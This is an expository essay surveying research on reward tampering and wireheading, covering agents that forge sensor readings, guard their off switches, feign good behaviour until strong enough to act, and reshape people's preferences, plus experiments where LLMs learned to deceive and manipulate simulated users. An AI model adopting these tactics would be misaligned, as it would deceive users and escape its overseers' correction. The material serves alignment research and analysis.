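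A limit on the agent's total reward would restrain it more reliably than a limit on its reward per step. Every agent in the table can receive at most 1 unit per step, yet the patient ones still have a lot of future reward to protect. An agent that values only the first 10 units of reward in its life, and doesn't discount them, has much less to protect. On average it will collect 9.56 units if the risk is 1 per cent per step and 9.96 if the risk is 0.1 per cent, so the lower risk gains it only 0.4 units. After ten successful steps it has no more reward to gain or protect, so it values all its options equally.

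*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* considers the benefits of giving an AI what it wants. It gives the example of a hungry dog, which works hard for a trainer who controls the food but is much less helpful when the trainer can't see it or when it has found spilled food. An AI that wants reward might be similarly unhelpful with research that people can't check. Giving it plenty of reward would weaken its motive to cheat, but only if a small amount is enough to satisfy it. An agent that wants its reward to continue forever would still care about securing future reward, however much it received today.

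All these calculations depend on the agent's own estimate of the risk, which may differ from the real risk. An agent that was certain of keeping control would have no reason to protect it. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* shows how AIXI, the idealised learner, could mistakenly come close to such certainty. AIXI never observes its own death, so each danger it survives makes it more confident that the world is safe. In the long run, its estimate of its chance of dying goes to 0, even if the real danger remains.

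Suppose an agent starts out thinking it equally likely that its world is safe and that its world has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent at each step. If it survives 100 steps, the probability it gives to the dangerous world falls to about 27 per cent. After 500 steps, that probability is below 1 per cent. A wireheaded agent that reasoned like this could grow careless about an off switch that its owners might use.

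But the agent learns this only about the actions it takes. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of an agent that can stay where it is or jump off a cliff. It never jumps, so it never gets evidence that jumping would be safe, and it may go on believing that it could die. Similarly, a machine that has guarded its switch from the beginning has no experience of leaving it unguarded, so its long survival gives it little reason to stop guarding it.

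The agent might also try to reach certainty by editing its own forecast so that p is 0, which would take far less work than defeating everyone who might interfere. It would make this edit only if it judged the future by the forecast it would have afterwards, much as a hedonistic agent judges the future by the utility function it would have after a change. An agent that used its present forecast would gain nothing, because the edit would not make it any safer.

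### A hackable reward as a safety valve

Some participants in online debates about AI safety have used the Lebowski theorem to argue that moderate progress in AI safety could be more dangerous than very little. They reason that an unsafe system will probably learn to tamper with its reward before it learns to do anything more dangerous, and that it then has no need to become more intelligent. An easily hacked reward would therefore provide limited protection. Making rewards harder to tamper with might remove that protection, because a system would have to become much more capable before it could cheat, and by then it might be able to do serious damage.

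The argument is right that a system that ruins itself while it is still weak does less harm than one that waits. But this safety valve works best on short-sighted systems, which need it least. Suppose a hack gives the maximum reward of 1 per step for ten steps and then destroys the machine, while honest work gives 0.5 per step forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the hack is worth 1.998 and honest work is worth 1, so the machine ruins itself. With γ = 0.99, the hack is worth only 9.6 and honest work is worth 50, so the machine declines the hack and can wait for one that it would survive.

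A system could also disable itself and still cause a problem, because it might first write a second program to keep its reward signal high. The system might then burn out its own circuits while the second program went on protecting them.

If the system does become harmless, it will also do no useful work, so its owners will switch it off, fix the fault and try again. Suppose each new design has a 90 per cent chance of disabling itself harmlessly, independently of the others. The chance that ten in a row do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Each repair also removes the easiest remaining way to cheat, so later designs are likely to have a lower chance of disabling themselves harmlessly than the first. Researchers who care about safety could decline to help with the repairs, but this would cause little delay, since anyone selling the system would also want it to do useful work.

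*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* tentatively proposes a more deliberate safety valve, an agent that seeks its own death, similar to Goldstein and Robinson's shutdown-seeking systems. Such an agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough, so its designers would not have to specify in advance what counts as dangerous behaviour. But according to the paper, a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and giving it a relatively safe way to die would be a significant design problem.

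Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* is a newer proposal that doesn't require the system to disable itself. It considers the possibility that flawed training will produce AI systems with bad motives whatever developers do, and suggests that developers try to influence which motives emerge. A system that learns to hack its reward would then also acquire a set of reward-seeking traits designed to be harmless. This is meant to make the system less likely to seek power over the long term. In terms of the formula, developers would be trying to produce a reward-seeker that gains almost nothing from a lower p, and they would have to do so with the same flawed training process that may produce the bad motives.

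## Defining utility over the world instead of the signal

The agents that seized control of their scores did so because they valued a signal. A cleaning robot that valued a clean room instead would have no forged score to defend. But it can only infer the room's condition from its sensors, so its designer has to define utility over the robot's model of the world.

### Utility from a learned model

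Bill Hibbard set out this approach in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent computes its utility in two stages:

1. It learns a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations. The model has variables for things the agent can't observe directly, such as dirt under a sofa.
2. It computes utility from those variables. Since it is rarely certain of their values, it averages over the possibilities.

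In symbols, the utility of a history h is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, m) × u₀(z)

where m is the model the agent has learned, z is a possible state of the model's variables, and u₀(z) is the score the designer gives to that state.

Suppose a robot can either clean a room, which works 80 per cent of the time, or tape a photograph of a clean room over its camera. If it doesn't clean, there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody else will. The uncovered camera is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so after the robot tries to clean, the camera will show a clean room with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

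| What the robot does | Chance that the camera shows a clean room | Chance that the room is clean |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Tapes up the photograph | 1.00 | 0.05 |

A robot that gets a utility of 1 when its camera shows a clean room will put a photograph of a clean room in front of the camera, while a robot that gets a utility of 1 when the room is clean will clean it. Both robots can have the same model and make the same predictions. They differ only in whether their utility depends on the predicted camera image or the predicted state of the room.

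Hibbard points out that this kind of utility function has to depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations, because the agent learns its model from both. If the robot has just cleaned, an image of a clean room raises its confidence that the room is clean from 80 to 97 per cent. If it has just taped up the photograph, the same image leaves its confidence at 5 per cent, because the camera would show that image whether or not the room was clean. A robot whose model ignored its actions would treat the photograph as an ordinary view of the room. If the model also assumed that the camera's errors were independent, three such images in a row would raise the robot's confidence from 5 to 97 per cent.

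The evidence for the approach was at first a few examples. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), a one-page note, Hibbard describes his earlier results as examples of agents that do not choose to delude themselves. He also uses himself as an example, writing that he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world predicts that addiction would stop him valuing his health and his relations with his wife.

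That is a good reason to refuse the drug, but it requires him both to care about things outside his own head and to judge the change by his present values, as a realistic agent does. A man who judged the change by his present values but valued only feeling good might well take the drug.

### Evidence of tampering

An agent can also discount a false image without a utility function over hidden variables. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) considered agents that assign utility to their whole history of actions and observations, which he called observation-utility maximisers. The robot's history includes taping up the photograph, so its utility function can give 0 to "taped up a photograph, then saw a clean room" and 1 to "vacuumed, then saw a clean room", although both histories end with the same image.

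This protection depends on whether the designer's function recognises the evidence. A robot that parks in front of a poster of a clean room has not touched its camera, so a rule against covering the lens would not apply. Everitt and colleagues face the same difficulty in defining input tampering in their 2021 paper on reward tampering, because putting a picture in front of a camera does not change how the camera works. They therefore say that an agent tampers with its input if it changes the relation between the features that matter for the task and its observations beyond the range its designers intended. An agent may turn its head under this definition, but it is tampering if it exploits a bug in a car's GPS receiver so that the car appears to have arrived.

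A reward function over whole histories can always prevent input tampering if some fixed policy reliably does the task. The proof uses a function that rewards the agent only for as long as it has followed that policy. In a grid world where the task is to bring a diamond to a goal area, such a function would reward the agent only for taking one step up, moving right and then stopping. But a designer who knew the right moves could program them directly. A useful reward function has to recognise success by routes that nobody has planned, which again requires it to recognise tampering.

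The same grid world shows when a model-based agent can do better. The agent sees only four squares, and it can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a particular square, like taping a picture to its lens. An agent rewarded for the diamonds it sees does best by filling all four squares with fakes and then looking at the goal area. Everitt and colleagues argue that a reward based on the agent's beliefs, which is how they interpret Hibbard's proposal, can remove this incentive. A fifth fake would clear the agent's view, so a model must track the real diamonds behind the fakes to predict future images well.

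If the fakes could never come off, and no other observation depended on the real diamonds, a model could predict every later image without representing the real diamonds. Training for accurate prediction favors models that represent progress on a task only if some possible future observation would reveal it. A cleaning robot with a second camera, or one that people sometimes talk to about the room, is therefore a better candidate for a belief-based reward than one that can permanently ruin its only sensor.

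### Reward as evidence about the goal

Someone still has to write u₀, which may be feasible when the goal is a clean room but is much harder for a vague aim such as making people happy. Dewey suggested value learning, in which the agent is uncertain about its true utility function and learns about it from what it observes. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* develops a version in which the evidence about that function is an ordinary reward.

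In this version, a person observes the state of the world and issues a reward equal to that state's true utility. The agent's sensors may alter this reward before the agent receives it. The agent has one set of beliefs, B, about which states its actions will lead to and what reward it will receive there, and another, C, about which utility function is the true one. When it receives a reward r in state s, it discards every candidate function that does not assign r to s.

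The paper illustrates this with a chess program that can reach either a neutral position or a loss and is unsure what its designers want:

| Candidate utility function | Probability | Neutral position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad (the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

If the program loses and fixes its sensor so that it always reads 1, it will receive a reward of 1 in the losing position. Only the second candidate assigns 1 to that position, so the program will treat that candidate as certainly correct and value the loss at 1. It values the neutral position at 0, so it loses on purpose. Its goal is to satisfy the true utility function, but it has arranged the evidence to favour a function that is easier to satisfy.

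This happens with any set of candidate utility functions. After a reward of r, every remaining function gives the current state a utility of r, so their average is also r. The naive value learner therefore ranks its actions exactly as a reward-maximising agent would, and has the same incentive to forge its reward.

The remedy is a restriction on the agent's actions. For every state s that an action might lead to, and every possible reward r, the agent's two sets of beliefs must agree:

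B(r | s) = C(r | s)

In the losing position, C predicts a reward of −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. If the sensor has not been tampered with, B predicts the same. If the program has rigged the sensor, B predicts 1 with certainty, so the restriction forbids rigging it. The agent can apply this test by comparing its own predictions, so the designer does not have to list the ways of tampering with a sensor.

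The restriction implies that an action by itself should not change what the agent expects to believe about its goal. This principle is adapted from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), which is about how an agent that is still acquiring its values can avoid manipulating the process. After an honest loss, the program would have a 1/3 chance of becoming certain that losing is good and a 2/3 chance of becoming certain that it is bad, so its expected belief would not change. With a fixed sensor, its belief that losing is good would always rise from 1/3 to 1. The paper compares this to checking a fridge for milk. Seeing milk should change your beliefs, but deciding to look should not.

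The main theorem shows that, for an agent restricted in this way, the value of an action reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

summed over states and candidate functions. The reward r has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. Losing is now worth (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(1) = −1/3, and the program prefers the neutral position. It can still learn, because the particular reward it receives may change its beliefs.

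An agent that maximised this formula directly, using its current beliefs about the goal at each step, would have the usual reason to stop itself from learning, because its goal would change whenever those beliefs did. The restricted agent avoids this problem because it evaluates outcomes using the beliefs it will hold after the reward arrives.

The theorem removes the agent's motive for tampering, but tampering remains possible. In the neutral position both candidates predict a reward of 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test, and the agent might leave it stuck. (The paper also allows a sensor stuck at 0 after a loss, but this seems to be a mistake, because C then assigns zero probability to a reward of 0.) To show that the agent will learn from undistorted rewards, the paper assumes that sensors go wrong only when the agent deliberately interferes with them, which excludes accidents and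 sabotage by others.

In its small experiment, the agent could choose any of 20 states, each combining one of five world conditions with one of four sensor conditions (honest, reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3). There were ten candidate utility functions, and rewards ran from −3 to 3. The reward-maximising agent always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at 3. The restricted agent first worked out its beliefs about the candidate functions from two states in which it knew the sensor was honest. It then chose among its permitted actions, which under most settings included only those with an honest sensor.

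This confirms that the calculation works when the agent can list every state and has a good way to match its two sets of beliefs. It provides little evidence about approximate beliefs, which the paper leaves as an open question. If the beliefs had to match exactly, small errors might rule out every action, and the theorem assumes that at least one is allowed. But tolerating a mismatch restores some of the incentive to tamper with the sensor. Suppose the chess program could let the two probabilities differ by up to 0.05. By making the sensor turn an occasional −1 into 1, it could raise the value of losing from −0.33 to −0.23. With a tolerance above 1/6, it would again lose on purpose.

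An agent with no reason to falsify evidence may still want more of it. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent learning its goal from a user might forcefully interrogate the user to learn faster. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) analyses the tradeoffs an assistant faces when it could interfere with observations. The assistant shares the user's reward function but has to learn what it is, and sharing that goal does not determine how it will treat information.

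### Finding the room in the model

All these designs need a utility function that correctly identifies what the designers intend. *Model-based Utility Functions* suggests that designers could start with specifications that will match particular objects and their states in the model the agent learns. A specification of a clean floor might also match a photograph of one. If the model is a neural network, the designers may not know which of its millions of numbers, if any, represent the floor.

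Testing the robot under normal conditions may not expose the mistake. Suppose its model has one variable for the room and another for the room as the camera shows it. With a good camera and a clear lens, the two will nearly always agree, so even if the designer has mistakenly attached utility to the second, the robot will clean until it finds the tape.

Even a utility function defined over the state of the world can favour tampering, because the sensor is part of the world and "the camera shows a clean room" describes a physical fact. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* shows that a value learner can't use experience to rule out such functions. Besides the intended function, there is another that gives each state whatever reward the sensor would report there, and the two agree whenever the sensor is accurate. If the second function starts with a tenth of the intended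 function's probability, it will still have a tenth after a million accurate rewards.

The paper's extended theorem avoids this by assuming that no candidate function depends on the sensor's condition. It also covers functions that depend on the sensor slightly. If changing only the sensor can alter utility by at most ε, the agent can gain at most ε by doing so. One proposal for constructing such functions is to apply the same small scoring rule to every part of the model's representation and add up the results, so that the sensor contributes little to the total. This could suit a designer who cares equally about every happy person in the world, provided the model's layout resembles the world's, but not one who wants a single room cleaned.

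Both the original theorem and the extended one require the designer to supply the candidate utility functions and their starting probabilities. If the candidates don't include the true utility function, the agent can't learn it. The theorems therefore assume that the designer has already solved the problem of finding the room in the model.

### When the model is wrong or changes

Hibbard concedes that his approach requires an accurate model, but replies that an agent with a bad one will fail in much simpler ways before it wireheads. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is true of gross errors, but a model can predict observations very well and still be wrong about what causes them. A robot that believed its photograph was a window would still avoid furniture and find its charger, but it would never clean the room.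 The theorem about value learning shows that the agent will aim for the best state its beliefs predict. Since the theorem does not require those beliefs to be accurate, this may not be the best state the agent could reach.

A utility function defined over the world can also fail when the agent adopts a better model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, uses "ontology" for the set of things an agent's model contains. He imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it replaces its model with a quantum one, atoms may not appear in it as well-defined objects, so its utility function has nothing to apply to. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and says the agent has to resolve it before it can plan to achieve its goal. If its code handled the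 missing objects by returning 0 for every state, the agent would have a constant utility function, as useless as "return 1", even though nobody had tampered with it.

A reward-maximising agent never has this problem, because its possible observations stay the same however its theories change. De Blanc notes that AIXI's design avoids the crisis for this reason, but he still finds the design unsatisfactory because AIXI's designers care about the world and not about the reward channel. An agent that values the world is harder to satisfy with a forged signal, but its goal depends on a description of the world that it may later replace.

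De Blanc proposes translating the old utility function into the new model. For each state in the new model, the agent finds the most similar old states and averages their utilities. It chooses the translation that makes the two models' predictions about the effects of actions and about observations match as closely as possible.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that there are five places. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best translation from ten runs of a search program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right. The new middle place matched the old second and third places about equally.

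The right-hand end is an easy goal to translate because the agent can see when it is there. For a harder goal, such as standing in the third place from the left, De Blanc's published figures show that the translation would have given a utility of 1 to the fourth place and about 0.5 to the third. The goal would have moved one place to the right because the old third place was next to the right-hand end, as the new fourth place is. Whether that is correct depends on what the designer meant, which can't be determined from the structure of the two models. It is correct if the designer wanted the agent to be near the right-hand end, but wrong if the designer wanted it to be at a power socket three places from the left.

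De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and offers it to start a discussion. An ontological crisis cannot arise in the value-learning theorem, because the theorem covers a single action and a single reward, with a fixed set of states.

### Changing the beliefs

If utility depends on beliefs, the robot might edit its stored belief about the room to "clean". This edit helps only if the robot scores the future by the beliefs it will hold then, as with a wireheaded agent's forecast of its own risk. If the robot uses its present model, it predicts that the room will still have only a 5 per cent chance of being clean after the edit.

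Everitt and colleagues recommend using the present model, and find that how the agent responds to model changes then depends on whether it plans for them. In their example, one model stores 90 per cent confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model stores the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first would encourage the opposite behaviour with the second. An agent that plans for this may try to keep its old model, even if the new one predicts better, unless it can also update the reward function to match. An agent that ignores future changes has no incentive to influence its model, so it won't resist an improvement, but it won't prevent the mismatch either.

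These results assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the model is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. A cleaning robot that displays its estimate of the room's condition on a screen violates the second assumption. If its owner cleans the room whenever the screen shows "dirty", the robot can get a clean room by lowering its estimate. Everitt and colleagues also require a reward function that correctly interprets the agent's beliefs, so the problem of identifying the room in the model remains.

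A badly chosen reward function can also make an honest agent avoid information. Suppose the cleaning robot has finished, is 80 per cent confident that the room is clean, and gets a reward of 1 if its confidence is above 50 per cent. If it doesn't look, it is certain to get the reward. If it looks, the camera has a 26 per cent chance of showing dirt, which would lower the robot's confidence to 31 per cent, so it does better not to look. Raising the threshold to 95 per cent reverses the incentive, because the robot then gets the reward only if it looks and sees a clean room. With Hibbard's average over possible states, the expected utility is 0.8 whether or not the robot looks, so it has no reason to avoid looking.

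## Objectives about human happiness and the incentive to change people

An agent whose goal is to satisfy people can make them easier to please, because people's standards depend on what happens to them. A cleaning robot has no such option, because a room has no standards. The agent could reach a maximal score by putting people into a state of permanent contentment, without forging a signal or rewriting its own utility function.

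### Perverse instantiation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote human happiness, and adds that promoting justice, freedom or ecological balance would raise similar problems. He calls it "perverse instantiation" when an AI satisfies its goal as written but in a way its programmers did not foresee and would hate.

A discussion of the book from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies goes through his examples. If the goal is to make people smile, paralysing their faces into smiles is more efficient than amusing them. If the programmers forbid direct interference with facial muscles, the AI can stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If they change the goal to making people happy, it can implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres and leave them on. Reason's review of the book, *Will Superintelligent Machines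 Destroy Humanity?*, adds an example in which the AI keeps trillions of human dopamine circuits in vats and continually doses them with chemicals.

Each amendment rules out one method and leaves the AI looking for the next easiest. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide, contrasts these failures with the many in which an AI doesn't do much. An AI that put people on electrodes would have been extremely active, even if the people themselves might be idle.

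### A machine trained on smiling faces

Ten years before his paper on model-based utility functions, Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build the results of this learning into more intelligent machines as their values. In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine, once powerful enough, would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

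Hibbard (2006), in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a person, and that molecular smiley faces would certainly not fool it. He also complained that Yudkowsky had criticised an idea that Hibbard had since replaced. In Hibbard's 2004 version, the machine keeps updating its notion of happiness according to whether the people it currently recognises agree.

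Yudkowsky (2006) replied the next day that nobody gives the machine its code to review and reject if the code does the wrong thing, because "The AI *is* the code." While the machine is weak, it can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody trains it to reject them. Once it can make them, its programmers' frowns count for little against an enormous number of tiny smiles.

Two years later, in *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky wrote that he thought Hibbard had confused telling a molecular smiley face from a human smile with deciding whether the smiley face counts as a smile. The first is trivial because the two images differ, but training examples may not settle the second. Suppose the training set labels three human smiles as positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative. The rules "human smiles" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit every label.

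A huge number of rules fit the labelled images. Even with only ten images left unlabelled, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to sort them into two groups, all consistent with the labels so far. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, so labelled examples can never cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

The argument shows that the examples alone don't determine which rule a learner will adopt, but not how often a real learner would adopt the wrong one. Every learner favours some rules over others, as Yudkowsky himself says, and one with biases like ours might learn the same rule we would.

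His other objection applies even to a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile. Once it was able to, the machine would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. Until then it would seem to work correctly, because pleasing its programmers would be its only way to get smiles. One commenter added that a machine that foresaw its later opportunities would have a much stronger motive to behave well, namely to keep its programmers from suspecting anything.

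### Understanding what people meant

A machine clever enough to do all this would probably also know that nobody wanted it, but knowing this need not change what the machine is trying to do. A car salesman may understand that a customer needs a cheap, reliable car and still sell her the one that earns him the most commission. His understanding of her wishes affects what he says to her, but he is still trying to earn the commission.

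A machine that values smiles has no reason to switch to valuing happiness just because it can tell the two apart. The better it understands the difference, the more easily it can find ways to produce smiles that don't require anyone to be happy.

Designers could try to use the machine's understanding of people to define its goal, so that it aims at whatever its programmers meant. This is a reasonable plan, and it is more feasible when the machine understands people well. But designers would still have to locate what the programmers meant in the machine's model, as they had to locate the room, and this target is much vaguer.

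### Satisfaction by whose tastes?

Suppose the designers succeed in building an agent that values people's satisfaction, as those people will judge it at the time. This agent has the same structure as the hedonistic agent, which scores each future moment with the utility function it will have then. People's preferences play the role of that utility function, and a person who is pleased with everything corresponds to a utility function that always returns 1.

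Protecting the agent's own goal doesn't solve this problem, because the agent keeps its utility function and changes other people's preferences. Even a perfect realistic agent could therefore have an incentive to modify people.

Take an assistant that chooses music for one listener over ten periods. If it serves her present tastes, each period scores 0.7, for a total of 7.0. It could instead spend two periods playing things she dislikes, at 0.3 each, until she acquires tastes that are easier to satisfy and score 0.95 from then on:

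2 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.95 = 8.2

By her original tastes, every one of those ten periods might be worth only 0.3.

| What the assistant does | Score by her tastes at the time | Score by her original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Serves her present tastes | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reshapes her tastes | 8.2 | 3.0 |

Over n periods, reshaping her tastes scores 0.6 + 0.95(n − 2), which exceeds the 0.7n from leaving them alone once n is greater than 5.2. An assistant will therefore change her tastes only if it plans at least six periods ahead.

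### A model of changing preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a general model of such cases. The standard model of a decision problem, a Markov decision process, has states, actions, probabilities for what follows each action, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the agent's action can affect the next θ as well as the next state of the world:

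T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

In the simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first rates being shown them at −100, but he rates it at +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. Over three steps, showing him the theories earns the system −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it converts him. Bob would want the system never to do this before his conversion and always to do it afterwards.

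The model doesn't say which Bob is right. Designers have to choose whose evaluation counts, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing:

| Scoring rule | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards influence that raises later scores |
| Final | The person's at the end, looking back | Rewards influence even more freely |
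| Initial | The person's at the start | Tends to lock in the starting preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the system | Can still favour influence, and gives up on improving the person's preferences beyond that development |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, if the system leaves that development unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
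| Myopic | The person's now, one step ahead | Less capable, and can still favour influence |
| Privileged | That of one set of preferences the designers pick | Somebody has to pick it, and it can still favour influence |
| ParetoUD | That of every cognitive state the person could reach | Often permits only inaction |

According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come closest to the real-time rule. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgements of finished answers, is closer to the final rule. Under the final rule, even the listener's transition to new tastes would not lower the score. If she looked back on all ten periods with her new tastes and rated each at 0.95, reshaping would score 9.5.

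The initial rule would protect her, since it gives reshaping only 3.0. But it would also keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he was one when the system learned his preferences. The rule can also lead an assistant to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet, then keeps him at it against his later wishes.

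Shortening the agent's planning horizon isn't a reliable remedy either. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple class of cases, if influencing people leads to a higher average reward in the long run, an agent using the real-time rule will do so once its horizon is long enough. A short horizon avoids this, but the agent then ignores delayed harm. For example, clickbait raises the next score but erodes users' trust later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

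The ParetoUD rule is the most cautious. It permits a policy only if the policy is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the permitted policies, it picks one that can't be made better under some of those preferences without being made worse under others. Suppose silence is worth 0.5 per period to the listener whatever her tastes. Music that suits her present tastes is worth 0.7, but if it would be worth only 0.4 under tastes she could acquire, the rule forbids playing it. The assistant must stay silent because of preferences she may never acquire. A rule meant to stop an agent from imposing contentment can therefore make doing nothing the best choice, as the credit for error-free work did for Eurisko.

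Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe influence most people would welcome. A therapist or teacher may have to do things that a client or pupil dislikes at first and values later. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) therefore proposes limiting how much influence a system may have. It measures how far a person's preferences move from where they would be under a baseline policy, and limits both the total shift and the shift in any single step. This would rule out a sudden conversion like Bob's. But the limits are the same whichever direction the preferences move, so they restrict a good teacher as much as a flatterer, and somebody still has to choose the baseline.

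### A rule against changing the judges

Hibbard (2015) returned to the problem in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, which describes a dilemma for agents that get their reward from people and can raise it by altering those people. If the agent always uses people's latest values, it keeps up as those values change, but it has an incentive to change them. If it uses their values at a fixed date, which its program periodically moves forward, it loses that incentive but may rewrite itself to stop the date from moving.

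His solution is to use the latest values but give a value of 0 to any action that makes people easier to please. The agent takes one stretch of history and asks how people would have valued it just before the action and how they value it at some later time n:

δ(n) = value by people's values at time n − value by their values before the action

Both terms use the same history, so a positive δ means the judges have become more generous. In the listener's case, δ would be positive after the reshaping, because the later periods score 0.95 by her new tastes and 0.3 by her old tastes.

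Hibbard offers three versions of the test. The strictest rejects an action if δ is ever positive, the second if the sum of the δs is positive, and the third if a sum weighted toward later times is positive. Suppose an action first makes people harder to please and then easier, with δs of −3, 0 and +2. The strictest test rejects it. The second accepts it, because the sum is −1. The third, with weights of 1, 2 and 3, gives −3 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 3 and rejects it, which seems right, since the lasting effect is to make people easier to please.

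The test compares people before and after an action, not with how they would have been without it. If a child grows to like olives while a robot is doing the cooking, the test penalises the robot. It would also penalise a treatment for depression that let patients enjoy the same days more. Hibbard doubts that anyone could prove the design safe. He expects statistical confidence at best, because the agent learns from penalties on its past actions, and whether it avoids similar actions in future depends on how well it generalises.

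### What language models learn from user feedback

The first direct experiments used simulated people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in repeated rounds on approval and disapproval from other language models playing users. It learned to encourage drug use in users who wanted encouragement, and to claim it had booked tickets when the booking had failed. When only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful answers, the model learned to recognise those users and give them harmful answers, while treating the rest properly.

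The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Filtering out bad conversations stopped the false claims about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change.

These conversations lasted one or two turns. Williams and colleagues found that training on longer ones, of up to ten steps, was too unstable to produce more harm. The model mostly learned tricks that brought immediate reward. The incentive to change someone's tastes over a long period, as in the listener's case, was largely untested.

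Meta has since tried a similar signal on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a Llama model to attract "Love" reactions. These are hearts that users of Meta's chatbot give to about one message in 1,000. In live tests, a version that gave these reactions a small weight in training got 9.7 per cent more hearts than the baseline, and one that gave them a larger weight got 28 per cent more. The models became more positive and bubbly, while their helpfulness and safety scores fell. When the training was pushed too far, the model kept signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!"

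That is a fairly mild kind of reward hacking. It shows that real users' reactions can make a model less useful, but a heart at the end of a chat is weak evidence of whether the user has changed. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), another experiment with simulated audiences, notes that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims, which is a reason to expect them to be harder to exploit.

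Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received more approval than average.

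One would expect this correlation if training on approval rewards harmful influence, but it doesn't show that training caused the behaviour. People who want a machine to decide for them may simply be pleased when it does. Some users who sent messages that Claude had drafted later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Their regret means that their earlier values had survived. A user whose values had really changed would have no reason to complain, so complaints and bad ratings will tend to miss the users who were changed most.

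Flattery is easier to measure, and researchers disagree about where it comes from. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which a bias in people's preferences skews the learned reward and then the model's behaviour. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), an analysis of one of Anthropic's preference datasets found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

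But Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training and found that most of the flattery was present before the preference stage. That stage increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and unlike Meta, their makers had not trained them on live users' reactions. Still, the result means that a model may have learned to flatter from the text and example answers it was trained on, rather than from being rewarded for winning approval.

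A model's habit of flattering people can change them, whatever caused the habit. Yang and colleagues cite research that links flattering models to more extreme attitudes, overconfidence and dependence in their users.

### The hedonist's answer and the experience machine

Ethical hedonists would not regard universal bliss as a failure, because they hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and suffering the only thing bad in itself. If they are right, a world in which everyone feels intense pleasure forever is better than ours, and horror at the electrodes is a prejudice about how pleasure ought to arise. They can point out that nobody in that world would suffer or want to leave, and that we already use drugs to relieve pain and despair without thinking the relief false.

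Hedonists also don't have to choose between the two Bobs' tastes, because they think pleasure is good whether a person's earlier or later self approves of it.

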